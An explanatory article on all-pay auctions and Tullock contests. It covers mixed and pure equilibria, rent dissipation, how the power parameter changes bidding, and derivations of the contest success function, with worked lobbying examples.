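# All-pay auctions with probabilistic allocation: equilibria, rent dissipation and the allocation of tasks

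## What is an all-pay auction, and how can it be decided by chance?

An all-pay auction is a contest in which every bidder pays its bid but only one receives the prize. For example, two firms lobbying a government for a single licence each pay for advisers, studies and campaigns before the decision, and the firm that fails to get the licence cannot recover the money. If the government instead sold the licence to the highest bidder in an ordinary auction, the losing firm would keep its money. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list lobbying, research races between firms, political campaigns and competition for promotion as the main uses of the model in economics. The "bid" in these contests is money or effort spent before the winner is known, and in most of them nobody holds an auction in the everyday sense.

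In the simplest version, the highest bid wins with certainty. An official might award a licence this way because bids can help show who values it most. The economics paper *Caps on Political Lobbying* considers a politician who wants to give a prize to the lobbyist who values it most but does not know how much it is worth to each one. Lobbyists with higher values spend more on average, so their spending is a useful sign.

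In the probabilistic version, a higher bid raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In a raffle, the simplest example, someone who buys two thirds of the tickets has a two-thirds chance of winning. Bitcoin, the digital currency, uses a similar rule, as Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025) explain in *Tullock Contests in the Wild*. Operators compete for the right to add the next block of transactions and collect the reward for it, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power. They all pay for their hardware and electricity, but only one receives the reward. Lobbying has no explicit draw, so the probability represents whatever else influences the official, which the firms cannot predict.

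### Bids, values and the power formula

Suppose that n bidders compete. Bidder i chooses a bid b_i of zero or more without seeing the other bids. Its value v_i is what winning is worth to it, measured in the same units as the bid. If p_i is its probability of winning, its expected payoff is

u_i = p_i × v_i − b_i

The bid is subtracted in full because the bidder pays it whether it wins or loses. In an ordinary auction where only the winner pays its bid, the average payoff would be p_i × (v_i − b_i). The standard model also assumes that bidders care only about their average payoff, however risky it is, and that they all know one another's values and the rule for choosing the winner.

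The most common rule for a probabilistic contest is the power formula, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, credits to the economist Gordon Tullock:

p_i = b_i^r / (b_1^r + ... + b_n^r)

In a Tullock contest, a bidder's chance of winning is their bid raised to a finite power r, divided by the sum of all bids raised to the same power. If everyone bids zero, the usual convention gives each of the n bidders a 1/n chance. When r = 1, the contest is called a lottery contest, because each unit of money works like one raffle ticket.

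The power sets how strongly a lead in bids counts. If one firm bids 2 and the other bids 1, the odds in favour of the higher bidder are 2^r to 1:

| Power r | Odds for the higher bidder | Its chance of winning | Chance of the lower bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
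| infinity | no limit | 1 | 0 |

At r = 0 every positive bid counts as 1, so all bidders have equal chances. To show what happens as r grows without bound, Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, divide the top and bottom of the formula by b_i^r. Bidder i's chance of winning becomes 1 / (1 + the sum of (b_j / b_i)^r over all rivals j). If i has made the highest bid, every ratio b_j / b_i is below 1, so (b_j / b_i)^r tends to zero as r grows. Bidder i's chance of winning therefore tends to 1, which means that the highest-bid-wins auction is the Tullock contest with infinite r.

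When the bids are close, even a large finite power can give results far from that limit, the highest-bid-wins auction, where any lead guarantees a win. With bids of 1.1 and 1, a power of 5 gives the higher bidder only a 0.62 chance of winning, and a power of 50 still leaves the lower bidder nearly one chance in a hundred.

Corchón notes that p_i can also stand for the fraction of the prize that bidder i receives, in which case the formula involves no chance. Garimidi and colleagues point out that the lottery contest then amounts to a sale at a single price, where the bidders divide one unit of a good and the price per unit is the sum of all bids. With bids of 2 and 1, the price is 3, so the first bidder gets two thirds of the good and the second gets one third. When r is not 1, bidders who bid different amounts pay different prices per unit. At r = 2, the bidder who pays 2 gets 0.8 of the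 good, at a price of 2.5 per unit, while the bidder who pays 1 gets 0.2, at a price of 5 per unit.

Bidders who care only about their average payoff value a two-thirds chance of the whole prize the same as a certain two thirds of it, so the same analysis applies whether the prize is awarded by chance or divided. Hillman and Long caution that bidders who dislike risk do not value the two equally.

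### Pure and mixed equilibrium

Economists predict the bids by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a pure equilibrium, each bidder bids a fixed amount.

Suppose the licence is worth 4 million to each of the two firms and the government uses the lottery contest. Bids of 2 million and 1 million are not an equilibrium. The firm that bids 2 million has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 4 − 2 ≈ 0.67 million. If it cut its bid to 1 million, its chance of winning would fall to one half, but its expected payoff would rise to 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1 million.

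Bids of 1 and 1 are an equilibrium. Against a rival that bids 1, a firm that bids b expects

4b / (b + 1) − b

A bid of 0.5 yields 0.83 million, a bid of 1 yields 1 million and a bid of 2 yields 0.67 million. The slope of the expression is 4 / (b + 1)^2 − 1, which is positive below b = 1 and negative above it, so the best bid is 1.

Now suppose the highest bid wins and a coin toss settles ties. Bids of 1 and 1 still give each firm an expected payoff of 1 million, but either firm could bid 1.01, win for certain and keep 2.99 million. The rival would then want to bid slightly more. When the bids approach 4, a firm that expects to lose does better by bidding nothing. Its opponent can then win with a tiny bid, so no pair of fixed bids is stable.

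The auction instead has a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one bidder draws its bid at random from a distribution. This randomness comes from the bidders' choices, not from the win rule, which is random only when a coin toss breaks a tie.

A cumulative distribution function, usually written F, describes such a strategy by giving the probability F(x) that the bid is x or less. In the highest-bid-wins auction for the 4 million licence, each firm draws its bid evenly from the range between 0 and 4 million, so F(x) = x/4, with x in millions. It therefore bids 1 million or less a quarter of the time. If F jumps at some amount, the bidder bids exactly that amount with positive probability. For example, a bidder who stays out of the contest half the time, and so bids 0, has F(0) = 0.5.

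F(x) is also the probability that a bid of x beats a bidder who uses F, provided that ties have probability zero. A firm that bids 1 against F(x) = x/4 wins a quarter of the time, so it gains 1 million on average and pays 1 million. A bid of 3 gains 3 million on average and costs 3 million. Every bid from 0 to 4 has an expected payoff of zero, and any bid above 4 makes a loss, so neither firm can do better than drawing its bid at random from F. Hillman and Samet (1987) turn this observation into a general test in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. Strategies form an equilibrium exactly when no fixed bid would give any bidder a higher expected payoff than its strategy does.

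### Rents and the dissipation rate

Much of the theory grew out of a question about waste. Hillman and Long define a rent as a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide, such as a monopoly's profit. The licence is a rent if it shields its holder from competition. Firms will spend money to get it, which economists call rent seeking.

Theft shows why the spending matters. A theft moves money from the victim to the thief and leaves the total unchanged. But thieves also spend time and resources planning, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, and society gets nothing for that effort. Tullock made this argument in 1967 about monopolies and tariffs as well as theft.

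The rent dissipation rate D measures how much of a prize the bidders spend in pursuit of it. When all of them value the prize at v,

D = expected total bids / v

In the lottery contest for the 4 million licence, the two firms bid 1 million each, so D = 2/4 = 0.5. The definition uses expected bids because the total in a mixed equilibrium changes from one play to the next. For example, two firms might each draw a bid of 3 million and together spend 6 million on a licence worth 4 million, even though neither has made a mistake.

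D measures spending, and how much of that spending is a loss depends on where the money goes. Baye and colleagues give an example in which producers lobby for the monopoly right to run a public utility and a consumer organisation opposes them, and they treat only a fraction of the lobbying outlay as waste. Money that reaches the regulator as bribes is a transfer rather than waste. In other contests the effort is itself useful. Corchón remarks that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest.

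### Why ability can count as value

Bidders often differ in ability or costs. For example, one firm may have better contacts and get more influence from the same money. The model needs no extra term for this, because a difference in ability affects bids in the same way as a difference in value.

Suppose that the licence is worth 12 to both firms and that the chance of winning depends on hours of lobbying. An hour costs the first firm 2 and the second firm 3. If e is the number of hours, the payoffs are

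first firm: 12p − 2e

second firm: 12p − 3e

Dividing a payoff by a positive constant does not change which choice makes it largest. Dividing each by that firm's cost per hour gives

first firm: 6p − e

second firm: 4p − e

These are the payoffs of two firms that have the same cost of effort but value the licence at 6 and 4 hours of lobbying. Baye and colleagues generalise this step. If winning is worth U_i to bidder i and a unit of effort costs it c_i, then its value is v_i = U_i / c_i, and bidders with higher values are stronger. Garimidi and colleagues state that this division also leaves the equilibrium bids unchanged in lottery contests.

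The division changes the units. A payoff of one hour is worth 2 to the first firm and 3 to the second, so anyone calculating the total cost of the contest in money has to multiply each firm's hours by its cost per hour before adding them. The method also requires a constant cost per unit. If each further hour cost more than the last, a single number could not represent a firm's ability.

### Origins of the model

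Early writers on rent seeking, which Anne Krueger named in 1974, generally assumed that competitors would spend as much as the rent was worth. Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a chapter first published in 1980, argued that this need not be true. He modelled the contest as a lottery in which competitors buy tickets, with an exponent that sets the returns from buying more. Hillman and Samet studied contests in which the largest outlay wins. They extended a two-bidder result that Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley had noted in 1978, and found that equal bidders together spend the full value of the prize on average, however few they are. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, let the contenders value the prize differently and found that this discourages those with low values from taking part. Baye and colleagues then worked out every equilibrium of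 the highest-bid-wins auction with known values. They found that there can be infinitely many with three or more bidders, whereas Hillman and Samet had claimed there were only a few.

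## How do bidders behave when the highest bid always wins?

When at least two bidders want the prize, a highest-bid-wins auction has no pure equilibrium, as in the auction for the 4 million licence, so every equilibrium is mixed. If one bid is above all the others, that bidder could lower it slightly and still win. If several bidders tie for the highest bid, each gains by bidding slightly more or, if the bid is already as high as the bidder's value for the prize, by bidding zero.

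### Two bidders

Let G_i(x) be the probability that bidder i bids x or less. A bidder who draws its bid at random must expect the same payoff from every bid in its range, because otherwise it would drop the less profitable bids. This condition is enough to work out the distributions, since each bidder's distribution has to make the other bidder indifferent.

When both bidders value the prize at v, this condition means that each draws a bid evenly between 0 and v, as in the licence example. The lowest bids almost never win, so they earn nothing on average, and every other bid must earn the same. Setting G(x) × v − x to zero gives G(x) = x/v, so each bidder bids v/2 on average.

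Now suppose v1 is greater than v2. Bidder 2 never bids more than v2, because it would lose money even if it won. Bidder 1 can therefore win for certain with a bid just above v2, so its expected payoff in equilibrium is at least v1 − v2. It must expect this much even from its lowest bids, which are close to zero, and this is possible only if bidder 2 sometimes bids exactly zero. Bidder 2 earns nothing when it bids zero, so its expected payoff from every other bid it makes must also be zero.

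The highest amount that either bidder ever bids must be v2. If it were lower, bidder 2 could bid slightly more, win for certain and make a profit. Bidder 1's top bid of v2 always wins, so its payoff is exactly v1 − v2. The two indifference conditions, for every x between 0 and v2, are

bidder 1: G2(x) × v1 − x = v1 − v2

bidder 2: G1(x) × v2 − x = 0

Solving them gives

G1(x) = x/v2

G2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1

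In equilibrium, bidder 1 draws its bid uniformly from between 0 and v2. Bidder 2 bids 0 with probability G2(0) = (v1 − v2)/v1 and otherwise draws its bid in the same way as bidder 1. Hillman and Riley found this equilibrium, and Baye and colleagues later proved rigorously that it is unique.

For example, let v1 = 2 and v2 = 1. Then G1(x) = x and G2(x) = (1 + x)/2. Bidder 1 bids 1/2 on average. Bidder 2 bids zero half the time and averages 1/2 otherwise, so its average bid is 1/4. When bidder 2 bids more than zero, its bid has the same distribution as bidder 1's, and each is equally likely to win. Bidder 2 therefore wins a quarter of the time. Its expected payoff is 1/4 × 1 − 1/4 = 0, while bidder 1's is 3/4 × 2 − 1/2 = 1.

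In general, bidder 1 bids v2/2 on average and bidder 2 bids (v2/2) × (v2/v1), so the expected total is

(v2/2) × (1 + v2/v1)

The expected total is less than v2 whenever the values differ, and it falls further as v1 rises because bidder 2 stays out more often. If v1 rises from 2 to 4 in the example, bidder 1's bid distribution does not change, because it depends only on v2. But bidder 2 now stays out three quarters of the time, and the expected total falls from 3/4 to 5/8.

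The auction also sometimes gives the prize to the bidder who values it less. When the values are 2 and 1, the winner's value is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75 on average, which is seven eighths of what it would be if bidder 1 always won. *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* (2015) proves that this is the worst case with two bidders. If the values are closer together, less value is lost when bidder 2 wins, and if they are further apart, bidder 2 wins less often.

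These results assume that bidders can bid any amount. In *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, Dziubiński and Jahn (2023) worked out what changes when bids must be in whole units. Suppose the two firms competing for the 4 million licence can bid only whole millions, and a coin toss settles ties. If one firm bids 0 or 2 with equal probability, its rival expects a payoff of 1 million from any bid from 0 to 3. If it bids 1 or 3 with equal probability, the rival's expected payoff is zero for any bid from 0 to 4. Each firm can use either pattern or any mixture of the two in equilibrium, so its expected payoff can be anything from 0 to 1 million, depending on its rival's choice.

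Restricting bids to whole units can also help the weaker bidder. With values of 5.5 and 5 units, the formulas of Dziubiński and Jahn give the two bidders payoffs of 0.75 and 0.5, compared with 0.5 and 0 when bids can take any value. But if both values are at least two units, each bidder's payoff is within one unit of the continuous model's prediction. The continuous model is therefore a good approximation when the bid increment is small compared with the prize.

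### Which bidders take part

Suppose that a third bidder, with a value v3 below v2, considers joining the two-bidder equilibrium. To win with a bid of x, it must beat both of the others. The probability of this is G1(x) × G2(x), which is at most G1(x) = x/v2. Its expected payoff is therefore at most

(x/v2) × v3 − x

This is negative for every positive bid, so the third bidder stays out. When the three highest values are all different, there is only one equilibrium: the two strongest bidders compete and everyone else bids zero. Hillman and Riley used this result to explain why few groups actively compete for political influence, and why those groups spend little compared with what is at stake.

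Equal values change the picture. Baye and colleagues found all the equilibria for every possible set of values, and the answer depends on which of the highest values are equal:

| Values | Number of equilibria | Who bids | Expected total bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 = v2 > v3 | One | Bidders 1 and 2 | v1 |
| v1 = v2 = v3, with or without further ties | Infinitely many | At least two of the bidders with the highest value | v1 |
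| v1 > v2 > v3 | One | Bidders 1 and 2 | (v2/2) × (1 + v2/v1) |
| v1 > v2 = v3, with or without further ties | Infinitely many | Bidder 1 and at least one of the bidders with the second-highest value | Varies, but never more than (v2/2) × (1 + v2/v1) |

In every row, bidder 1's expected payoff is v1 − v2, which is zero if the two highest values are equal, and every other bidder's expected payoff is zero.

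### Three bidders with equal values

Suppose three bidders all value the prize at v. In one equilibrium, two of them bid as they would if the third were absent, and the third stays out. In another, all three draw their bids from the same distribution G. A bid of x must then beat two rivals to win, so the indifference condition is G(x)² × v − x = 0, which gives G(x) = √(x/v).

There is also a whole family of equilibria between these two. Choose any number b between 0 and v, and let bidder 3 bid either zero or some amount above b. At bids above b, all three bidders are active, so each must use √(x/v). Since bidder 3 makes no positive bid below b, it bids zero with probability √(b/v). Bidders 1 and 2 compete with each other at bids below b, and each wins there only if bidder 3 has stayed out. Their indifference condition is

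G(x) × √(b/v) × v − x = 0

which gives G(x) = (x/v) / √(b/v).

In Baye and colleagues' example, v = 1 and b = 1/4, and bidder 3 stays out half the time. Below 1/4, bidders 1 and 2 use G(x) = 2x, and above 1/4 all three use G(x) = √x. If bidder 1 bids 0.1, it beats bidder 2 with probability 0.2 and bidder 3 with probability 0.5, so it wins a tenth of the time and breaks even. If bidder 3 bid 0.1, it would beat each rival with probability 0.2, so it would win with probability 0.04 and lose 0.06 on average. Bidders 1 and 2 therefore bid aggressively enough in the low range to deter bidder 3 from bidding there.

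The number b does not depend on the values or on any other feature of the auction. It describes only what the bidders expect of one another. The average bids for v = 1 are:

| b | Chance that bidder 3 stays out | Average bid of bidders 1 and 2 | Average bid of bidder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 each | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.354 each | 0.292 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 each | 0 | 1 |

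The bidders spend a total of 1 on average in each of these equilibria, because somebody who values the prize at 1 always wins it and every bidder's expected profit is zero. This holds for any number of equal bidders, so an organiser who collects the bids has no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another.

With more than three equal bidders, each bidder beyond the first two can have its own entry point b. Hillman and Samet had found only the equilibria in which some bidders stay out completely and the rest all bid in the same way. Baye and colleagues showed that if m bidders have the highest value, up to m − 2 active bidders can bid zero with positive probability. Hillman and Riley had claimed that at most one could.

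### One strong bidder and several equal rivals

Economists often model an established firm or politician as one strong bidder who faces several identical challengers. This case also has infinitely many equilibria, but the total amount bid is no longer the same in all of them.

Let the values be 2, 1 and 1. If one of the weaker bidders stays out, the other two bid as in the earlier example and spend 3/4 in total. If instead the two weaker bidders use the same strategy, the distributions for x between 0 and 1 are

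G1(x) = x / √((1 + x)/2)

G2(x) = G3(x) = √((1 + x)/2)

The expected total is then (5 − 2√2)/3, or about 0.724. In a third equilibrium, one of the weaker bidders bids either zero or more than 1/2, and the expected total is about 0.728.

An extra active bidder lowers the total because the strong bidder bids less. In every equilibrium, the higher of the two rival bids must have the same distribution, (1 + x)/2, to keep the strong bidder indifferent. The strong bidder therefore faces the same competition from one active rival as from two. But when both weaker bidders are active, each must also beat the other, so they can break even only if the strong bidder bids low more often. The strong bidder's average bid falls from 0.5 to about 0.448, while the average total from its rivals rises only from 0.25 to about 0.276.

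Expected payoffs lead to a general formula. Let E1 be the strong bidder's average bid and P1 its chance of winning. It expects v1 − v2, so

P1 × v1 − E1 = v1 − v2

The other bidders break even, so together they bid (1 − P1) × v2 on average. Combining these two facts gives

expected total bids = v2²/v1 + (1 − v2/v1) × E1

Total spending is highest when the strong bidder has only one active rival, because the strong bidder then bids more than in the other equilibria. It is lowest when all the bidders with the second-highest value use the same strategy. An official who keeps the bids as bribes would therefore prefer only one active challenger. The choice of equilibrium can also affect how much of the spending society wastes. Even the highest total is less than 1, the amount the two weaker bidders would spend if the official excluded the strong one.

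*On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* proves that bidders always spend, in total, an average of at least half the second-highest value. The total approaches this limit when a very strong bidder faces many equal rivals who all use the same strategy. The prize also goes to a weaker bidder more often when several weaker bidders are active. The winner's average value can fall to about 84% of the highest value when there are many rivals, each with a value about 57% of the strong bidder's, compared with 87.5% in the worst case with two bidders.

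These equilibria contradicted claims that only two bidders would ever compete. Hillman had claimed this in a 1988 book on protectionism for contests between one strong bidder and several equal rivals. Stephen Magee, William Brock and Leslie Young had argued in 1989 that having two active sides was a general property of political contests. Baye and colleagues replied that this follows only if two contenders value the prize more than anyone else does.

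### Why there are no other equilibria

To prove that the list of equilibria is complete, Baye and colleagues first show that any equilibrium must take a restricted form, and then solve the indifference conditions.

In equilibrium, no bidder can choose any exact amount above zero with positive probability. Suppose one bidder bids exactly 0.5 with probability one tenth. A rival about to bid just under 0.5 could bid just above it instead, raising its chance of winning by a definite amount for almost no extra money. If the prize were worth only 0.5 to the rival, it would bid zero instead. Either way, nobody would bid just under 0.5, so the first bidder could lower its bid slightly without winning any less often.

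The bids also cannot leave a gap between zero and v2. If nobody bid between 0.3 and 0.4, a bid of 0.4 would win no more often than a bid of 0.3, so nobody would bid 0.4 either. At least two bidders must be active at every level, because a bidder alone in some range could move to the bottom of it and win just as often.

A single bidder can still have a gap in its bids, but only between zero and its entry point b. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 have the same value and are both active up to a bid of 0.3, where bidder 3 stops and bidder 2 continues. Bidder 2 would then be more likely than bidder 3 to have bid below 0.35, so bidder 3 would win more often with a bid of 0.35 than bidder 2 does. Since bidder 2 breaks even at that bid, bidder 3 would make a profit, so it would not have stopped.

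The reasoning about payoffs in the two-bidder case also applies to larger auctions. Nobody bids above v2, so the strongest bidder can secure v1 − v2, and the others earn nothing. Given these payoffs and the entry points, the indifference conditions have exactly one solution, so equilibria can differ only in their entry points. If no two bidders share the second-highest value and no three share the highest, the entry points are also fixed and the equilibrium is unique.

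The infinite families of equilibria depend on exact ties. Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, notes that they disappear if the values change slightly so that only one bidder has the highest value and only one has the second-highest. If the values are 2, 1 and 0.99 instead of 2, 1 and 1, the third bidder does not bid and the expected total of the bids is 3/4. If the values are 1.01, 1 and 0.99, the third bidder again never bids, though it could win a third of the time if all three values were equal.

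This makes the extra equilibria less important where values differ for many small reasons than where there is a reason for them to be equal, such as a cash prize for firms with the same costs. Baye and colleagues suggested that the extra equilibria might explain why an incumbent in a presidential campaign typically faces more than two challengers. This would require the challengers to value the office equally. Nearly equal values might be enough if the model is only an approximation, but the effect of a small difference in values makes that doubtful. Baye and colleagues also called the multiplicity of equilibria "troublesome", because it was not clear how rational bidders should play, and left it to experiments to find out how people actually play.

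### Many prizes and other kinds of cost

Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, extended the model to any number of identical prizes and to costs that can rise with effort at any rate, constant or not. Each bidder chooses a score, and the m highest scores each win one of the m prizes. Costs can differ between bidders.

Siegel's main result is a formula for expected payoffs that does not require working out how anyone bids. A bidder's *reach* is the highest score at which it would not lose money if it won. When bidders are ranked from highest to lowest reach, the *threshold* is the reach of bidder m + 1, where m is the number of prizes. Each bidder's expected payoff is what it would earn by winning with a score equal to the threshold, or zero if that amount is negative.

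With one prize and ordinary bids, each bidder's reach equals its value and the threshold is v2, so the strongest bidder expects v1 − v2, as before. With two prizes and four bidders who value a prize at 5, 4, 3 and 1, the threshold is 3 and the expected payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Adding a third prize lowers the threshold to 1 and raises the expected payoffs to 4, 3, 2 and 0.

The proof resembles the argument for two bidders. No bidder chooses a score above its reach, so each of the top m bidders can beat everyone ranked below them by scoring just above the threshold. This guarantees each of them at least the stated payoff. They cannot earn more, because they must sometimes score close to the threshold or above it. Otherwise, bidder m + 1 could win for certain with a lower score and make a profit.

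The cost of losing does not appear in this result. Suppose that the organiser returns half of every losing bid when the values are 2 and 1. The payoffs are still 1 and 0, as Siegel's formula implies, but the bids change. Bidder 2's indifference condition becomes

G1(x) × (1 − x) − (1 − G1(x)) × x/2 = 0

so G1(x) = x/(2 − x), and bidder 1's average bid rises from 0.5 to about 0.61. The bidders respond to cheaper losses by bidding more, and this removes any gain from the refund.

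The formula needs two conditions. Only bidder m + 1 can have a payoff of exactly zero from winning at the threshold, and its costs must still be rising as its score approaches the threshold. Siegel gives an example in which the second condition fails. Two bidders compete for a prize worth 1, and a score of x costs the stronger one 0.9x. The weaker one's cost rises to 1 at a score of 0.1 and stays at 1 for every score up to 1. Its reach is 1, so the formula gives the stronger bidder a payoff of 0.1. But the weaker bidder gains nothing from scores above 0.1, and in one equilibrium neither bidder goes higher and the stronger one earns 0.91. In another equilibrium the stronger bidder earns 0.1, and Siegel proves that every contest of this kind has at least one equilibrium that agrees with the formula.

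The method also assumes that a bidder's rivals affect its chance of winning but not what the prize is worth. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, consider two lobbyists who give money to a candidate. Each contribution makes the candidate more likely to take office, so it also raises the value of the favour the other lobbyist hopes to win. A bidder's payoff then depends on its rival's whole distribution of bids, and Betto and Thomas have to find the shape of the distributions before the probability of a zero bid. They show that two bidders still have only one equilibrium, but that a bidder with higher costs and a lower value than its rival can sometimes earn more.

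Siegel's model also gives a reason, other than ties, for more than two bidders to compete for one prize. Three firms seek a monopoly worth 1. A score of 1 costs the first firm less than 1, the second exactly 1 and the third more than 1, but the third firm can achieve low scores at very low cost because of its reputation or earlier investments. If it stayed out, the other two would sometimes choose low scores, and it could beat them at a profit. All three firms therefore take part in every equilibrium, although only the first has a positive expected payoff. But with m prizes, no more than m + 1 bidders take part if, at every score, bidder m + 1 has lower costs relative to the value of the prize than the bidders ranked below it. This is why only two bidders are active in an ordinary auction for one prize when all the values differ.

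A large enough head start can end the competition. If the third firm starts with a score that would cost the first firm the full value of the monopoly to reach, there is a pure equilibrium in which the third firm wins and nobody spends anything.

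## How does the power parameter change the behaviour of equal bidders?

In a lottery contest, where the power parameter r is 1, two equal bidders make fixed bids that add up to half the prize. These bids rise in proportion to r until they add up to the whole prize at r = 2. Above r = 2, and also when the highest bid always wins, the bidders randomise and together spend the whole prize on average. Further increases in r change the pattern of their bids but not their average spending.

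### Why use the power formula?

Economists have justified the power formula mainly by listing properties that a win rule should have or by modelling a judge who makes mistakes.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the formula from a list of properties. The key one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two bidders to depend only on their own bids. If three firms bid 3, 2 and 1 in a lottery contest, their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the third firm withdraws, the others' chances rise to 3/5 and 2/5, but the odds between them are still 3 to 2. Another property, anonymity, means that two bidders who swap bids also swap chances. If higher bids always help, these properties imply that each bid b has a score f(b) and each bidder's chance is its share of the total score.

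The power formula also needs homogeneity, which means that multiplying every bid by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. Doubling a bid must then multiply its score by the same factor whatever the original bid was. If that factor is 4, f(b) is proportional to b². In general, f(b) must be proportional to b^r, but these properties do not determine r.

Homogeneity means that the choice of currency doesn't affect the odds, but also that a bid of 2 against 1 has the same odds as a bid of 2 million against 1 million. Skaperdas derived another rule in which the odds depend on the difference between bids instead of their ratio. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain that economists use this rule less because several standard models have no pure equilibrium under it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives can also be unrealistic. If an official first chooses a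 technology and then a supplier, a new firm's chance of winning comes mostly at the expense of firms with the same technology.

The other justification gives r a meaning. Fu and Lu (2007), in *Unifying Contests*, consider an organiser who wants to reward the highest output but observes it with error. To obtain the power formula, let the organiser choose the bidder with the highest score

s_i = r × log(b_i) + e_i

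where e_i is a random error. Dividing every score by r does not change who wins, and it gives log(b_i) + e_i/r. The power therefore measures the precision of the judgement, because a higher r makes the error smaller relative to the bids.

The errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error of x or less is exp(−exp(−x)). Its standard deviation is about 1.28. An error of that size makes a bid look 3.6 times as large as it is when r = 1, but only 1.14 times as large when r = 10.

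To derive the formula, suppose that bidder i's error is e, and let t = exp(−e). Bidder i beats bidder j if e_j is less than e + r × log(b_i/b_j), which has probability exp(−t × (b_j/b_i)^r). The probability of beating every rival is the product of these terms. Since t has the density exp(−t), averaging over its possible values gives

p_i = ∫ exp(−t × (1 + the sum of (b_j/b_i)^r over all rivals j)) dt, with t from 0 to infinity

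The integral equals 1 / (1 + the sum of (b_j/b_i)^r over all rivals j), which is the power formula.

The Gumbel distribution approximates the largest of many independent random draws, so Fu and Lu argue that the formula suits contests that reward each participant's best attempt. An architect, for example, submits only their best design. Similarly, if three firms in a research contest run 5, 3 and 2 independent trials of the same kind, each of the ten trials is equally likely to produce the best idea. The firms therefore win with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in a lottery contest.

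Other kinds of error can give different results. Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley multiplied each bid by a random number from an exponential distribution and gave the prize to the highest product. With two bidders, this gives the same chances of winning as the lottery contest. But by Fu and Lu's calculation for three bidders, bids of 2, 1 and 1 give the highest bidder a chance of 8/15, compared with 1/2 in the lottery. Fu and Lu interpret this rule as rewarding the competitor whose worst performance is best.

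Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, argues that the derivation from noise also implies a minimum bid of one instead of zero, and that this minimum guarantees an equilibrium in the basic model.

Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, studied a more general rule for very large contests, under which everyone whose noisy performance exceeds a cutoff wins. Besides standard continuity and monotonicity conditions, this rule requires that entrants agree about which of two sets of rivals is tougher. If one set gives a grant applicant a lower chance of winning than the other does, it must not give any other applicant a higher chance. Azrieli and Chambers suggest testing this with data on research grants, using each proposal's later impact to estimate its quality.

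### How fixed bids rise with the power

Let n bidders compete for a prize that each values at V. If a bidder bids b and wins with probability p, a small increase in its bid raises p at the rate r × p × (1 − p)/b. At its best positive bid, an extra unit of money must add exactly one unit to its expected winnings, so

b = r × p × (1 − p) × V

If everyone bids the same amount, p = 1/n. This gives

bid of each bidder = r(n − 1)V/n²

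D = r(n − 1)/n

In the lottery contest for the 4 million licence, each of the two firms bids 1 million. Raising one bid by 1% costs 10,000 and increases the chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 10,000. At r = 2, the same increase adds half a percentage point, worth 20,000. The firms therefore keep raising their bids until a 1% increase costs 20,000, at 2 million each.

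These bids form an equilibrium only if nobody would do better by bidding zero. Substituting the best bid into the payoff gives

pV − b = pV × (1 − r(1 − p))

This is negative if p is less than 1 − 1/r. With equal bids, p = 1/n, so the bidders avoid a loss only if

r ≤ n/(n − 1)

This condition is also sufficient. When r is 1 or less, each extra unit of money adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so the payoff has a single peak. When r is above 1, very small bids have little effect on the chance of winning, so the payoff falls below zero as the bid rises from zero. It then rises to a peak and falls again. Comparing the peak with the payoff from bidding zero is therefore enough.

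| Number of bidders | Largest r for which all bid the same fixed amount | Each bid at r = 1, as a share of the prize | D at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each bidder bids less when there are more rivals, but the sum of the bids rises. At the largest r in each row, the bidders spend the full value of the prize and expect no profit. A contest with many bidders therefore has an equilibrium of this kind only if r is close to 1 or below it.

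With two bidders and r below 2, the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any other bid would lower a bidder's payoff. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that no other equilibrium then exists, even if a mediator can coordinate the bids. The mediator draws a pair of bids at random, and each bidder decides whether to follow the recommendation before seeing it. In some games this arrangement could let the bidders collude to spend less, but it cannot here.

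### When some bidders stay out

With three or more bidders, a contest can still have a pure equilibrium when r is above n/(n − 1), provided some of them bid zero. Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A general analysis of rent-seeking games*, found all the pure equilibria and stressed the importance of each bidder's reaction curve, which shows its best bid for any bids by its rivals. When r is above 1, this curve jumps down to zero once the rivals bid enough.

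For example, if three firms competed for the 4 million licence at r = 1.8 and all used the formula for equal bids, each would bid 1.6 million and lose about 0.27 million on average. If only two firms take part, each bids 1.8 million and has an expected payoff of 0.2 million. The third firm stays out because any positive bid would lose money on average. A bid of 1 million, for instance, would win about 15% of the time and lose an average of 0.41 million.

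Any of the three firms could be the one that stays out, and nothing in the contest determines which. Although the firms are identical, two of them expect a profit and the third gets nothing. This equilibrium requires the firms to share an expectation about which two will compete.

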